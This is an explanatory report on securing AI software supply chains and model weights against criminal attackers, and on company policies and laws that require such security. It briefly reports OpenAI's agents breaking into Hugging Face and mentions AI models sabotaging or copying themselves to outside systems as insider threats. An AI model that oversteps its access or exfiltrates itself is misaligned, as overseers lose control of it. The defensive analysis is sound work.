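Maintainers who automate their releases used to keep a publishing token in the build pipeline, where malware could steal it. Trusted publishing, which LiteLLM adopted after its March breach, removes the need for a stored token. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and which release procedure may publish the package. Each time the procedure runs, GitHub issues a signed statement identifying the procedure, and the registry exchanges the statement for a credential that expires within minutes. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, PyPI introduced the method in April 2023 and npm followed in July 2025.

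Trusted publishing requires the registry to identify the repository correctly. npm initially checked the repository's name but not the permanent number that GitHub also assigns. If a maintainer had renamed or deleted a repository, a stranger could register the old name and publish new versions of the package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that the firm Bloom Security found the flaw, and that nobody knows whether attackers used it. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October 2026 but did not say whether it covers packages that had used trusted publishing before then.

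Trusted publishing also fails when the attacker controls the pipeline. npm has therefore offered staged publishing since May 2026. The pipeline uploads a release to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends restricting the pipeline to the queue, so that malware inside it can't publish directly. A similar rule on PyPI, which hosts LiteLLM's package, would have made the October attack on LiteLLM much harder, because the attacker supplied both approvals with stolen tokens. The remaining weakness is the person who approves. GitHub lets any maintainer with publishing rights approve a release, so a project with one maintainer has no second reviewer.

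Registries also scan new releases, but scanning is a poor substitute. npm now holds each release for 5 to 15 minutes while software checks it. In September 2026 the security firm Aikido found four packages that contained a worm identical to one from May but had still passed the check. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* explains that the two files had the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so a simple lookup would have caught the worm.

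### What an attestation proves

A provenance attestation lets users check a release's origin themselves. PyPI has two kinds. One identifies the trusted publisher that uploaded the file. The other, if valid, proves that a named build platform produced exactly this file from a particular version of the source code, following a particular set of build instructions. With the second kind, users can detect an impostor's lookalike package built from another repository, provided they know which repository to expect.

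It doesn't prove that the source code was harmless, that the maintainers wanted the release, or that no other code interfered with the build. The May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, used the last of these gaps. SLSA (2026), a project that defines levels of build security, describes three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automatic check ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges.
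2. That code left tampered files in a cache, where build jobs keep files for reuse to save time.
3. When the maintainers' real release job loaded the cache, the attacker's code read the job's temporary credential from memory and published 84 malicious files across 42 packages.

The attestations correctly named the repository, instructions and platform, because the genuine pipeline had produced them while running the attacker's code. The attacker forged nothing and did not need a stored token. InfoQ (2026) reports that TanStack confirmed nobody had stolen its npm tokens.

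npm's attestations meet SLSA's build level 2, which requires a hosted build platform that signs the record. Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build can't tamper with another's cache or reach the signing credential. SLSA argues that a level 3 platform would have prevented the attack. It is defending its own standard here, but the argument is convincing for this case. It would not have saved LiteLLM in October, because an isolated build of malicious source code is still malicious.

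Compromised packages have also carried valid provenance in attacks other than TanStack. In June, malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages all had valid attestations, according to getcommit.dev's *32 Red Hat Packages Had Valid Provenance. All 32 Were Compromised*. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports another compromised package with valid provenance in September.

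Attestations are more useful when someone looks for changes in them. Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026) describes warnings that appear when a release comes from a different repository than the last one, or when a project stops providing attestations. A missing attestation means little by itself, since many older releases never had one. TanStack could have caught its attack with a different alert, for releases from failed jobs. Both of the release jobs that published malware failed, and SLSA says such an alert would have revealed the attack within minutes.

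An independent party can provide a stronger check by building the same source on separate machines and comparing the results. This works only if the same source always produces an identical file, and few organisations have the resources to do it for everything they install.

### Between publication and installation

A team that specifies exact package versions does not automatically receive a malicious new version, which is why users of LiteLLM's container image escaped the March attack. A version number may not be enough for the components of a build pipeline, because attackers can move a version tag to malicious code, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's. Specifying a commit hash prevents this, because the hash always refers to the same code.

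Fixed package versions also matter for agent skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a skill's script names a package without a version. The package is harmless, or doesn't exist yet, when someone reviews the skill, and the attacker publishes the malicious version later. The paper says that fixing versions would prevent this with almost no effort from the author. The initial work is small, but someone then has to keep updating the versions, or the skill will go on using packages with known flaws.

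Another defence is to wait before installing new releases, so that researchers and scanners have time to find the malicious ones. Developers call this wait a cooldown. Nesbitt (2026) reports that the engineer William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that in eight, the attackers had a window of less than a week to infect users. The attacks of 2026 mostly fit this pattern. In both attacks on LiteLLM, the malicious versions were on PyPI for less than two hours. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), an article by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a tampered package from Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents, that researchers detected after about 11 minutes.

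But lists of known attacks leave out undiscovered ones, which a short delay can't stop. The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 was publicly available for about five weeks before anyone discovered it. In December 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* reported a campaign that had been running on PyPI since 25 September. Its malicious code stayed encrypted unless particular software was already loaded, as it usually would be in a real project, so scanners that tested the packages in isolation didn't detect it.

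Waiting a week before installing new releases seems to cause little inconvenience. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) reports that one company's seven-day rule blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days. The ones Jurković looked at were ordinary releases, so the rule had delayed some updates and, as far as anyone could tell, stopped no attacks.

Delaying updates also delays security fixes, which is the more serious drawback. A company that waited seven days to fix the web-framework flaw that criminals were exploiting within 48 hours in late 2025 would have been exposed for roughly five days after the attacks began. Some update tools therefore lift the delay when someone publishes a security warning about the version in use. Datadog adds that a delay doesn't protect against accidental flaws, which can remain in a package for years.

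Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait rely on others to install first. This is partly right, because the first LiteLLM attack was discovered through a crash on a user's computer, which would have happened a week later if everyone had been waiting. But security firms scan new releases without waiting for victims, as the 11-minute detection time for Tensorlake suggests, so having more users wait wouldn't delay every discovery.

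Settings can also fail without anyone noticing. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) mentions an investigation of an attack on Nx's code-editor plug-in. The investigation found that an old version of an installation tool had ignored the delay its users had set. Newer versions of two such tools stop with an error if they don't recognise a setting.

npm has blocked install scripts by default since July 2026 (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*). These scripts run automatically when a package is installed, and the Tensorlake malware used one. The block doesn't stop malicious code that runs later, when a program loads the package. OpenSourceMalware also expects developers on a deadline to approve scripts by reflex, as people do with other permission requests.

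A company can enforce such rules centrally on every laptop and pipeline. Help Net Security's *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026) says that GitHub's firewall also covers coding agents. Covering agents may soon matter more than developers' own habits, since Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing them.

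### Checking models and data

A company can block the known ways of hiding hostile code in a model file by accepting only safetensors files and refusing to run loading code from strangers. Refusing this code rules out few models, since few on Hugging Face include their own loading code. But pickle files can also arrive inside ordinary packages, and Island, the security firm that found the PyPI campaign, advises treating the files as code. Safe formats don't protect against a backdoor in the model's weights.

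Model signing lets users detect tampering after publication. The publisher computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key, and users check the signature before they load the model. An attacker with a stolen access token could still replace a model on a hosting site, but could not sign the replacement with the publisher's key. Signing does not detect backdoors introduced by poisoned training data, because the publisher would unknowingly sign the backdoored model.

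Hashes can protect datasets that consist of web addresses. If the dataset's author records a hash of each page or picture, users can detect when someone has bought an expired domain and changed its content. But websites often resize or edit their material for innocent reasons, and a strict check would discard all of that material too.

A component inventory lists the packages, models and datasets in a product. It doesn't stop any attack, but it can save days when a company needs to find out whether it has the tampered component, especially one like LiteLLM that is often installed with other software. The inventory has to include build tools as well as what the company ships. A list of only shipped components would have left out Trivy, which probably exposed far more organisations than LiteLLM did. Chang and colleagues recommend tracking provenance and dependencies, among other controls, but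 their framework doesn't measure how much these help.

### Making stolen credentials less useful

Short-lived keys work well against thieves who wait. Thieves made heavy use of the two stolen keys that Wiz traced only after several days, by which time keys with a one-hour life would have expired. Short-lived keys are less effective against the criminals in Unit 42's cases, who used stolen credentials within minutes, or against an intruder who still has access and can steal the next key. Even a limit of weeks can disable forgotten keys. NuGet, Microsoft's package registry, recently cut the maximum life of its keys from 365 days to 30. A 30-day limit would have disabled the key that LiteLLM failed to revoke, which was more than four months old when the attacker used it.

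Attackers can still do damage with a short-lived key if its permissions are too broad. UNC6426 used a pipeline's temporary credentials to create an administrator, which narrow permissions would have prevented. But working out which permissions each program needs takes time, and a mistake can break a working system. Narrow permissions also can't prevent LLMjacking with an AI key, because the key must allow calls to the model.

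Spending limits can stop a theft like that one from becoming ruinous. The thief who supplied Jet Night ran up nearly $1 million in just under eight hours:

$1,000,000 ÷ 480 minutes ≈ $2,100 a minute

A daily limit of $1,000 would have cut the thief off after about half a minute, if the provider had enforced it immediately. The victim's own AI services would have stopped too, which is presumably why many companies don't set a limit. Unit 42 has found that attackers with privileged accounts remove billing limits and turn off alerts, so the account that controls the limit should be separate from those that developers use every day.

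Unit 42 also recommends network boundaries, so that a key works only from the company's own systems and is useless to a reseller. These boundaries don't help against an intruder already working inside those systems, like the criminal who set up a team of AI agents in the victim's cloud.

After a theft, the owner has to revoke every old credential at once. Trivy's developers replaced theirs over a few days, LiteLLM's developers missed one, and both suffered a second attack. However, Mishcon de Reya reports that the malware in the Tensorlake package monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen and could, under some circumstances, erase the victim's home directory if the owner revoked one. It therefore makes sense to disconnect the infected machine before revoking anything.

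### Keeping the weights in

The simplest way to protect model weights is to keep fewer copies. Each extra copy gives attackers another chance to steal them, and protecting the main copy carefully doesn't secure a forgotten duplicate on a test server. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests a compromise in which researchers work with the weights through software that doesn't let them copy the file.

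Limits on outbound traffic slow a thief who has already reached the weights. If a company's limits cut what a thief could send from 100 GB to 10 GB a day, stealing a 2 TB model would take 200 days instead of 20. Compressing the file 14-fold, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, would cut the 200 days to about two weeks. A company that sells access to a model also has to let its answers out, and a thief can hide data in them. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

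They agreed much more about confidential computing. Many of them independently called it the next big step, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Despite the 2025 experiments with interposers, confidential computing still makes theft harder for a criminal who breaks in over the internet.

RAND also recommends developing dedicated hardware for weights. Banks already keep their most important encryption keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key internally but never release it. An equivalent for AI would hold the weights, accept questions and return answers, with no command for exporting the weights. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked such a module eighth in importance among measures for AI security, but it is not among their six most cost-effective. The module would have to hold terabytes and run the model at full speed, which no key-storage device has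 to do. It also would not prevent distillation, because an attacker can train a copy using only the model's answers.

### RAND's SL2 and SL3

Most non-state attackers fall within OC1 to OC3, so SL2 and SL3 are the levels in RAND's scheme meant to stop them. Confidential computing first appears at SL4, and the special hardware belongs to SL5.

| Area | SL2 | What SL3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Encrypted, stored only on servers, with every copy monitored | Central storage on dedicated machines; access only through software that makes copying difficult |
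| Access | Hardware security keys for sensitive actions, and a log of each one | Approval by more than one person; automatic and manual checks for unusual activity |
| Software and suppliers | Frequent updates; a review of each supplier's security | Very frequent updates; a software inventory; suppliers as secure as the company itself |
| Staff | Regular training and drills | A programme to detect insider threats |
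| Buildings | Guards and visitor logs | Searches for intruders and unauthorised devices |
| Testing | Outside reviews and rewards for reported flaws | Elite outside teams that also test what an insider could do; decoys |
| Design | Good standard practice with no blind spots | Two independent layers of security |

SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice applied everywhere, which works against opportunists because they look for the one server that somebody forgot. SL3 is designed for attackers who have something unexpected, such as a zero-day or a job at the company, so it requires a second layer of security. SL4 requires four layers to stop states. Most companies don't face that threat, so SL4 would be an unnecessary expense for them.

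The experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL2 and differed somewhat on SL3. They agreed less about which measures give the most protection, so a company that can afford only half of them gets little help in choosing.

The two levels also have gaps, because RAND designed them to protect weights. Its overviews mention neither spending limits nor a delay before installing new releases. SL3 does limit how often each credential can be used to query a model. This is meant to hinder people trying to copy the model, but it would also slow down a reseller. The demand for very frequent updates conflicts with a seven-day delay unless the company makes an exception for security fixes.

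### One tampered package, control by control

Suppose a developer installed the malicious Telnyx package on 27 March 2026, on a Linux laptop that held an AI key and a cloud credential. According to the security company Akamai, the package fetched a second program disguised as a sound file, then collected data, encrypted it and sent it to the attackers. Telnyx removed the malicious versions within a few hours and later adopted trusted publishing.

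| Control | What it would have prevented | What it would not have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing at Telnyx | An upload with a stolen token | An upload through a hijacked pipeline |
| Separate approval of releases | Probably the release | A release that a maintainer approved without looking |
| Checking attestations | Probably nothing, since Telnyx had not yet adopted trusted publishing | The installation |
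| Exact versions with hashes | An automatic update to the malicious version | A deliberate update that day |
| Seven-day delay | The installation | An attack that stays hidden for longer |
| Blocking install scripts | Nothing, because the code ran when a program used the package | The theft |
| Allowing outbound traffic only to approved addresses | The download of the second program, and the theft | A theft through an approved site, such as GitHub |
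| Short-lived credentials | Use of the credentials after they expired | Use in the first minutes |
| Narrow permissions | Access to unrelated systems | Misuse of the access the developer needed |
| Spending limit | Most of an AI bill | Theft of data |
| Revoking every credential | Later use of the stolen credentials | Anything the attackers had already done |
| Component inventory | Nothing, but it would help to find other affected machines | The theft |
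| Weights only on servers | Copying of weights from the laptop | Access to the servers with the developer's credentials |

Four of these defences could have kept the malicious code off the laptop. Two were up to Telnyx, and the developer's employer controlled the other two, the exact versions and the delay. The delay would have worked even if the developer had asked for the newest version.

A defence that stops one attack can fail against another. In October, LiteLLM's trusted publishing did not stop the attacker, but waiting one day before installing new releases would have protected anyone who installed from PyPI. Against the campaign that Island found, even a two-month wait would have failed for the earliest packages. Whichever controls a company uses before installation, it therefore also needs controls that limit the damage afterwards.

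### Who bears the cost

Volunteers maintain much of the software that AI companies depend on. Trusted publishing, release approvals and extra identity checks make work for them, and most of the benefit goes to companies that don't pay them. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that automatic update tools already interrupt maintainers with many low-value messages. Delaying updates may reduce this burden slightly by combining several into one.

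Overworked maintainers are also a security risk. The XZ Utils attacker spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust before planting the backdoor. Two-factor authentication wouldn't have helped, because the attacker had become a legitimate member of the project.

Some measures make open projects less open. LiteLLM moved its releases to a private repository. After two takeovers, Arch Linux stopped letting volunteers adopt abandoned packages in its user-run collection. This also excludes honest people who would have repaired them. Among measures for use inside AI companies, RAND's experts most disputed those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

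Protection that people have to switch on spreads slowly. Of the 1,462 popular projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied, 135 (about 9 per cent) had adopted a delay in Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, in its first ten months. One more had misspelled the setting and so had no delay. In August 2026 Dependabot made a three-day delay the default. Robert notes that pnpm, a rival to npm's installation tool, now waits 24 hours by default, while npm's own delay is still off by default. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) observes that many of GitHub's recent changes alter defaults in this way. Changing defaults probably protects more people than adding another optional feature would, because it also reaches those who never read security advice.

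Nearly all these measures lack controlled evidence. RAND's levels rest on expert judgement, and vendors such as Akamai and Unit 42 recommend controls that they also sell. The case for delays is better documented than most, but it rests largely on Woodruff's ten attacks. Tanaka and colleagues studied who uses delays and how, but left whether they work to later research. Researchers could use Dependabot's new default to test this by comparing how many malicious releases reached Dependabot users before and after August 2026, but they would have to account for other changes registries made that year.

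## What do AI companies and laws require against non-state attackers?

A company that trains frontier models has to decide for itself how strong an attacker to plan for, so it can't rely on default settings. The leading companies have published some of these decisions, and laws in the European Union and California now require them to describe their security. The smaller suppliers that criminals broke into in 2026 have much lighter duties, or none.

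### Four companies' promises

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies and lists protection of model weights among the elements their policies share. The policies differ in how clearly they specify which attackers the weights should be protected against.

| Company and document | Attackers it plans to withstand | Attackers it leaves out | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
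| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard (May 2025, still maintained) | Activists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, untargeted state campaigns | States that target it specifically, about ten non-state groups with a state's resources, insiders who can reach the weights | Auditors and testers it hires; outside reviewers for some risk reports |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Anyone without authorisation | – | Independent assessors |
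| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Those that RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4 would stop, depending on the model's abilities | Those above the chosen level | Mainly internal councils |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Hackers in general, as far as is feasible and commercially practicable | – | Mainly senior managers |

Google DeepMind recommends only SL2 for a model that could help people make biological weapons. SL2 isn't meant to stop crime syndicates, and it is a lower target than Anthropic's for a similar danger. But the recommendation is a minimum, and Google's actual security may well be stronger. Meta's promise is the hardest to hold the company to, because Meta itself decides what is commercially practicable.

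OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's security mainly in terms of standards and controls. OpenAI aligns its programme with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and commissions SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over several months. These audits show that a company follows its stated controls, but not whether those controls would keep out a gang with $1 million. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of an earlier OpenAI policy, asked the company to say which attackers it expected to withstand and to publish the results of outside tests.

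OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company restricted network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned training run of one kind. The restrictions were meant to contain OpenAI's own models, but they would also hinder a human intruder.

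### Whom ASL-3 covers

Anthropic's list of attackers is the most specific. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company adopted its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4, before it had determined whether the model needed it. The standard is for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its security half requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

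Anthropic left out states that specifically target the company, because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not make those states much more dangerous. A government that can devise new attacks on Anthropic can presumably also hire weapons scientists. The exclusion therefore makes less sense for a model whose abilities a state can't easily get elsewhere.

The treatment of insiders is more questionable. Anthropic distinguishes "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights, from "sophisticated" ones, who have that access or can request it. The standard originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but on 14 May 2025, days before the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its list of past changes that the feared disaster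 requires many people to have an unguarded model, that this is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights.

That argument works if the thief keeps the model or sells it to one buyer. But an employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded copy, much as the LLaMA leak did with a far weaker model. RAND also counts such employees as OC3 attackers. ASL-3 therefore covers most kinds of non-state attacker but leaves out employees, who have the most direct access to the weights. Some of its controls still help against them, such as requiring a second person to approve any access to the weights.

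Critics have also questioned whether Anthropic meets the standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that "corporate espionage teams" must include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies run Claude in their data centres, so their staff are physically close to the machines that hold its weights. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including checks on insiders. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the details of those controls are secret.

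### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. In the version in force since July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections but doesn't repeat the list of attackers. It now argues that a fixed list of controls is too rigid for future models, and that a developer should instead make a strong case that its protections are good enough.

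The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4, the level for stopping most state operations, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or that could automate the work of top research teams. For the research models, it also recommends protection against insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company also dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, though it didn't weaken any existing protections.

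Even Anthropic's promise to keep ASL-3 is about effort more than results. Its safety roadmap says the company will maintain the rigour of its protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". No company could guarantee that, but this wording means that a theft would not by itself show that Anthropic had broken its promise.

Outsiders check the policy in two ways. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were good. Outside experts may also review the company's risk reports, and must do so when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. These experts see almost everything, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish their disagreements. Their review of Anthropic's reasoning is useful, but they don't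 try to break in. Anthropic hires testers to do that, and it doesn't have to publish what they find.

### The EU's security goal

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on. The requirement covers models that pose "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does.

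The Act doesn't define "adequate". The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show by other means that it meets the same legal duty.

Each company that signs must define a security goal that specifies which attackers its protections are meant to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors". States aren't mentioned by name, so they are covered only if the company counts them in that last group. The March 2025 draft was stricter and set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final version lets each company set its own level, taking into account what its models can do.

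The Code is stricter than ASL-3 about insiders. It makes no exception for employees who can access the weights, and it asks for background checks on them. It also treats an AI model that tries to sabotage the company or copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider. Anthropic therefore has to plan in Europe for people its own standard left out. It has since set a target of January 2027 for keeping central records of all its critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff.

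The Code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, since a thief would gain little from it. If someone steals the weights of a covered model, the company has five days from discovering the theft to send the authorities a first report. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is:

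€20 billion × 0.03 = €600 million

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by people inside or outside the company. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first big developer to publish one. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both the California law and the EU Code.

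SB 53 doesn't set a level of security. A developer can publish a modest plan, follow it and comply. But it breaks the law if it ignores its own plan or makes false statements about it, so a published promise is now more than a voluntary one. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company with the full set of duties, that is:

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2 per cent of annual revenue

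The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Theft of weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, so if a gang stole a leading model and sold it, the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone until somebody was hurt. The EU Code handles this much better, because early warning is most useful before a thief uses the model.

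New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Guidance without penalties

The American standards agency NIST issues voluntary guidance. Its most relevant document, SP 800-218A of July 2024, adds advice on AI to an older guide to writing secure software. It recommends that developers protect weights and training data from unauthorised access and changes, and suggests stronger measures where the risk justifies them, such as approval by several people or machines with no network connection. In December 2025 NIST also published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which covers protecting AI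 systems, using AI in defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

NIST organises its guidance by task rather than by attacker, which makes it useful to companies of any size, but it doesn't define how much security is enough. The guidance has some force because others adopt it. For example, Anthropic says its security programme draws on NIST's software guide and general catalogue of controls, and customers can require their suppliers to do the same.

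### Which suppliers the law reaches

Most of the break-ins of 2026 happened at companies that the laws on frontier AI don't cover. Fireworks ran other developers' models, Railway and Vercel hosted applications, and LiteLLM and Trivy were software tools. In the EU, broader cybersecurity laws cover some businesses like these.

| | EU | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the most capable models | AI Act: adequate security, incident reports | Published framework, incident reports |
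| Cloud providers and data centres | NIS2 Directive: security measures, first report of a serious incident within 24 hours | No duties |
| Model hosts | NIS2 if the service counts as cloud computing | No duties |
| Companies that sell software | Cyber Resilience Act: reports since September 2026, secure design from December 2027 | No duties |
| Foundations that support free software | Light duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, no fines | No duties |
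| Volunteer maintainers | Generally no duties | No duties |

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software in the EU to report severe incidents, including attacks that could put malicious code into their products. The second attack on LiteLLM happened six weeks later. LiteLLM gives most of its software away but also sells a commercial version, so it may well have had to report the attack. The law wouldn't have applied to the same attack on a package that a volunteer maintained in their spare time.

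Exempting volunteers makes sense, because many would stop publishing software if they risked a fine, but it leaves a gap where attackers have been most successful. Large AI companies fill part of this gap through contracts. Anthropic requires vendors that host its data or infrastructure to have a documented security programme, independent audits and recognised certificates. It has no contract with the author of a free package and can't demand the same of them, so it has to check the package itself.

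American companies that these state laws don't cover still have other duties, such as telling people when someone steals their personal data, as Uber did after the Fireworks breach.

### How other dangerous industries do it

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American schemes for enforcing security standards in other industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. The organisations that set up these schemes, some of them run by industry, had all concluded that market forces alone would not produce enough security.

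The researchers found four elements that such a scheme needs:

- an organisation in charge with enough authority, money and expertise
- security requirements that tell companies what they have to protect and how well
- verification, such as audits and compulsory reports
- enforcement, through penalties or the loss of a benefit such as the right to sell to the government

Schemes in which one of the elements was weak had more security gaps, and fewer companies complied with them. Mitch and colleagues add that requirements should be proportionate to a company's risk and resources, and regulators should consult the companies affected.

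By this standard, SB 53 is weakest on requirements and verification. California can fine a company, but the company writes its own requirements and no inspector has to test whether it meets them. The EU is stronger on verification because the Commission can demand documents and evaluate models itself. It is still weak on requirements because each company chooses its own security goal. Fines are of limited use when it is unclear what level of security a company should have reached.

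Mitch and colleagues also compared four ways to govern AI security in the United States:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | High | High | High |
| Approval needed to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
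| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The first option would need a new law from Congress and a new institute in the Department of Commerce. The institute could inspect companies, run its own simulated break-ins and suspend a company's operations. Mitch and colleagues think this option has the best chance of producing defences that hold against states. One of the lighter options might be enough for a government that only wants to stop criminals.

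### How strong an attacker to plan for

The best argument for defending against non-state attackers first is that companies can do it. SL2 and SL3 rely mostly on known measures, while RAND's 2024 study judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Criminals are also behind most attacks, and much of what stops them hinders states too. A company that tries to defend against spies first may overlook basic mistakes, such as an old API key left in a public file.

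Opponents reply that a security target that leaves out states becomes less relevant as models improve, because ordinary criminals have little use for a system that can do AI research, but a rival government would want it badly. A reader commenting on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety requires, argues that once AI speeds up AI research more than fivefold, it must be secure against the best-resourced states, which the commenter equates with at least SL5.

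Anthropic partly agrees, since it recommends SL4 for such models, but it doesn't promise SL4 because of competition. It argues that if one developer paused to build stronger defences while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. This is a real problem, but every developer can make the same argument, so each can wait for the others while all their models become more attractive to states. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors if they all show strong safety measures, but this helps only if some developer adopts them without waiting for the rest.

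Regulation could break this deadlock by binding every developer at once. Anthropic's policy suggests another way to lower the security standard: planning only for the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. If the leading states joined such a regime and complied with it, companies would no longer have to treat them as threats. Relying on this would be risky, because a state can secretly steal weights while claiming to comply.

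The two sides disagree more about when to begin the slower work than about where to start. Defending against a state may require separate networks, different buildings and checks on hardware suppliers, none of which a company can add in a month. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that it had postponed the accompanying physical security. Most companies that only use AI can reasonably defend only against criminals and dishonest staff. A frontier developer that puts off the slow measures until a state takes an interest will have the model long before the defences are ready.
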